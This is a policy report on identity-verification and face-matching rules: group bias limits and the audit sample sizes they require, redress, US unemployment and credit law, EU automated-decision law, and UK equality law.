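Face-verification software must also work nearly as well for each group as it does overall. If it wrongly rejects 0.6% of everyone, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of any one group, which is a 25% higher rate. The same rule applies to false matches. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. They must also use one fixed threshold for everybody, so they cannot use the separate thresholds discussed earlier.

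To check the rule for software at the 1% limit, an auditor has to tell a group whose true rejection rate is 1% from one whose rate is 1.25%. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of failing a fair product and wants an 80% chance of catching an unfair one. On the bell curve, those chances correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations:

people per group = ((1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.0125 × 0.9875)) ÷ 0.0025)² ≈ 10,600

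Only 576 of the 3,991 volunteers in the GSA study were in the darkest skin band. A study that recruited people in the same proportions would need about 73,000 volunteers to get 10,600 in that band. An auditor needs even more volunteers to check more accurate software, about 107,000 per group if it wrongly rejects 0.1% of people overall.

Measuring false matches takes fewer volunteers, because researchers can compare each person with everyone else. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1.25 in 10,000 takes about a million comparisons, and 1,500 people form more than a million pairs. The pairs aren't fully independent, so a real test would need somewhat more volunteers.

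A provider can use a smaller sample and compare the measured rates, as the example in the guidelines does, but many of the results will depend on chance. Suppose software rejects 1% of people overall and the provider tests 576 people from one group. If the group's true rate is also 1%, its measured rate will exceed 1.25%, and the software will fail, about 22% of the time. If the group's true rate is 1.5%, the software will pass about 37% of the time.

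The rule covers only the biometric part of the check, so a gap caused by the document test would not break it. If it applied to the whole process, the GSA study's best product, Marmot, could reject at most 13.1% of any group, while the study's own margin allowed 15%. The rule would also be easier to enforce, because checking the 13.1% limit would take only about 900 people per group. A gap of 2.6 percentage points is much easier to detect than one of a quarter of a point.

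However, a ratio allows a larger gap between a group's rate and the overall rate when a product rejects more people. Hedgehog, which rejected 53.1% of genuine people, could reject 66.4% of one group and still be within 25% of its overall rate.

### Publication, redress and exceptions

Providers must have independent bodies periodically test their face-matching and attack-detection software, and must publish at least a summary of the results. They must also publish the results of their document software tests, but independent testing of that software is only recommended. None of these rules requires a provider to publish the false rejection rate for the whole process.

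The provider must offer an easy way to find and use a process for resolving complaints about failures and delays, and must assess whether that process works. The provider must also document how it handles errors and exceptions. Offering a trusted referee is only recommended, and so is letting someone vouch for an applicant, except when the applicant is under 18.

If a provider does use referees for record mismatches, the referees must consider evidence that explains a partial mismatch. This would help Rosa, whose Social Security record still has her old surname, if she can prove the name change. A provider may not refuse someone over a suspected duplicate account in its database until a person has reviewed the match. It also may not verify identity by asking questions drawn from credit history or other personal records, which people with little credit history struggle to answer.

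Some requirements conflict. A referee who helps someone after a failed fraud check must receive a summary of the failure. Unless the referee compares the faces before reading it, the summary could lead them to defer to the software. Providers must also stop rejected applicants from working out which of their details matched official records, because thieves use that information to correct stolen data. A genuine applicant may therefore never learn that an old address caused the failure.

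Applicants can use the complaints process even if they never become customers. But the guidelines are a technical standard, so they don't by themselves give a rejected person a right to sue.

### Objections from advocates and vendors

Worker advocates want states to go further than the guidelines do. NELP's *ID Verification*, a guide to state practice and reform, asks for independent audits of every part of a vendor's process in real-world conditions, with public results. The guidelines require independent tests of the biometric software only, and let the provider do its own assessment of how that software performs in realistic conditions. NELP also wants states to accept expired documents when people prove their identity in person, which the guidelines leave to each provider. One bad decision it cites is the rejection of a birth certificate for having "too many folds to be real", which limits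 on face matching would not prevent.

Vendors object mostly to cost and duplication. The final text still requires each relying party to review its provider's fraud programme periodically, so it keeps the duplicate reviews that ID.me opposed. If providers published the failure and abandonment rates that ID.me wanted measured, the public would learn more about false rejections than it does from face-match results.

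### Unemployment claims: accept first, check later

American states must offer a hearing to people whose unemployment claims they deny, but someone who can't file because of an identity check has no denial to appeal. According to Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023), Labor Department guidance therefore requires states to accept an application before checking identity. Michele Evermore, a former deputy director in the department's unemployment insurance office, said a state may use a check but can't make it "the front door that makes the decision".

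The underlying text is less direct. U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 16-21* (2021) lists three points at which a state may check identity. The earliest is after the state has received an application but before it enters the application in its benefit system. A state can therefore keep a doubtful application out of the system, but it must have received one. Whenever it checks, it has to:

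1. tell the claimant what the problem is, which documents would solve it, where and by when to send them, and what happens if they don't reply
2. decide whether the evidence is sufficient
3. if it isn't, issue a written decision that gives the reasons and explains how to appeal.

Under the same letter, states may not let an automated system make a finding of fraud. They may stop future payments to someone who doesn't reply, but silence alone doesn't prove that earlier payments were wrong.

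Once a state has started paying a claim, it needs a reasonable basis to pause payment, such as its own data analysis. It must then decide the claim by the end of the week after the one in which it found the problem, or resume payment until it decides. California suspended payments at the start of January 2021, three months before the letter. Under this rule, it would have had to decide most of the 1.1 million claims by about the middle of that month or resume payment. The claimants who waited more than six weeks would have been paid much sooner, but the state would also have paid some thieves sooner.

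Many states still require claimants to prove their identity before they can start an application. NELP reports that 10 of the 27 agencies that required proof of identity did this in late 2022. By mid-2024, 14 of 31 did, according to the Digital Benefits Network's *2024 Edition* (2024), from researchers at Georgetown University. The number of agencies that required the check only after the claimant had applied also rose, from two in the first round of the research, according to Digital Government Hub's *UI Dataset Analysis* (2023), to nine in 2024.

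The researchers used public information and filed no claims, so they couldn't see what happens to people who fail an identity check. Some of the 14 agencies may let them continue and prove their identity later. States must also offer telephone or in-person alternatives, but Julia Simon-Mishel, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told Route Fifty that long telephone waits can make the alternatives a "false choice".

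Checking identity first also removes the evidence needed for an audit. Simon-Mishel pointed out that when a vendor checks people before they reach the application, the state has no record of who tried to apply. The 2021 letter acknowledged that even when a state receives the application, there was no mechanism for reporting denials made before the claim entered the benefit system. The letter also told states to remove certain identity-related changes to claims from the random samples they use to measure errors.

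States have a practical objection to accepting every application. Some were receiving hundreds a day that obviously came from bots, and their officials asked Evermore whether they had to issue an appealable decision for each one. A state could send these notices automatically. Bots can reply or appeal, which takes up staff time, but automatic notices would still cost far less than investigating every claim and would preserve genuine claimants' right to appeal.

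Enforcement is weak. The department can withhold a state's administrative funding or its employers' tax credits, but Evermore knew of no case in which it had done either over this issue. Withholding the money would also hurt the claimants the department was trying to protect. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 11-23, Change 2* (2025) gives states that use the department's identity service 12 months, or another agreed period, to fix any failure to follow the rules.

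The U.S. Department of Labor has been stricter about alternatives to online checks. Its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 11-23* (2023) requires states to offer a non-digital option that doesn't take substantially more time or effort, and to test any face recognition they use for bias. After the department moved its post office checks into Login.gov, it told states that these no longer count as non-digital, because applicants must first pass some checks online. States therefore need another non-digital option, according to the department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 10-26* (2026). The same letter confirms that states no longer have to send the department data on individual claimants. The department had planned to use that data to compare how well the service worked for different groups.

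### Credit and banking in the United States

Two federal laws protect people whom a lender or bank turns away. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a completed application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. The act covers anyone who applies for credit, including people who never became customers, but not applicants for a bank account with no credit attached.

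The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies more widely but depends on where the information came from. If a company refuses someone because of a consumer report, such as a credit file or a ChexSystems record, it must name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then request a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. Applicants have these rights even if they never become customers, so they can use them to correct an old address or a wrong fraud marker.

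The notice and dispute rights in the Fair Credit Reporting Act are much less useful to an applicant when a selfie check fails. A face matcher's score usually comes from the applicant's own photographs, not from a consumer report, so there may be no agency to name and no file to correct. Some companies that sell identity data also say that their products are not consumer reports. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would have brought more data brokers under the act, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

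Neither law requires a bank to repeat the check or accept other evidence. Federal anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify new customers and to have a procedure for cases where they can't, including when to refuse an account. They set no limit on mistaken refusals.

### Automated decisions in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, customer or not. Under Article 22, an organisation may fully automate a decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision is based on biometric data, as in face matching.

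A refused bank account or benefit claim would probably count as significant, but a failed age check on a website often would not. The right also depends on how much a human contributed to the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that staff had little more than a symbolic role in some of Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, so those decisions counted as automated. Gatekeepers therefore can't avoid the rule just by having someone approve a decision without reviewing it.

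Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice are relevant to vendors and rejected applicants. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an identity vendor whose score determines the outcome may have duties of its own. In the second case, a mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held in 2025 that the person was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

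Rights over automated decisions do least for people who drop out of a check. Someone who abandons the selfie step can ask for a copy of their data but may struggle to show that anyone made a decision about them, and someone who never started because they have no smartphone has no data to ask for. Britain still gives people the right to be told about an automated decision, have a person review it and challenge it, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions in more circumstances when they don't rely on sensitive data such as biometrics.

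The EU's AI Act adds little protection for most people rejected by a face check. Its list of high-risk systems includes remote biometric identification, which picks people out without their active involvement, but explicitly excludes one-to-one verification used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A face check of this kind might still be high-risk under another heading if it is part of a system that decides eligibility for public benefits or manages workers. Anyone affected by a decision could then ask for an explanation, whether or not they ever became a customer. The duties for those high-risk systems do not apply yet.

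### Equality law in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 protects people seeking a service as well as those who already have it, so an applicant can sue a bank or website that rejected them. Workers and job applicants have similar protection and bring their cases to an employment tribunal, as the courier Manjang did.

A check that applies the same rule to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts people of one race, sex or age at a particular disadvantage, unless the gatekeeper can show it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, so the dispute is likely to be about whether a better product or an easy second route was available. The applicant first needs some evidence of a group disadvantage, but vendors seldom publish rejection rates by group. Because Uber settled with Manjang, that case produced no ruling on how much evidence is enough.

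Disabled applicants have a more direct claim. A service provider must make reasonable adjustments for them and plan for their needs before anyone asks. A blind applicant therefore needs to prove only that the process put them at a substantial disadvantage and that a reasonable alternative existed, not that the software rejects blind people more often.

Public bodies must also consider how their systems affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, but the court held that the duty still applied. Although the case concerned searching crowds, a benefits agency that buys a face matcher with undisclosed training data would face the same question. The act offers no comparable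 help to someone rejected only because they own a cheap phone, since poverty is not a protected characteristic.
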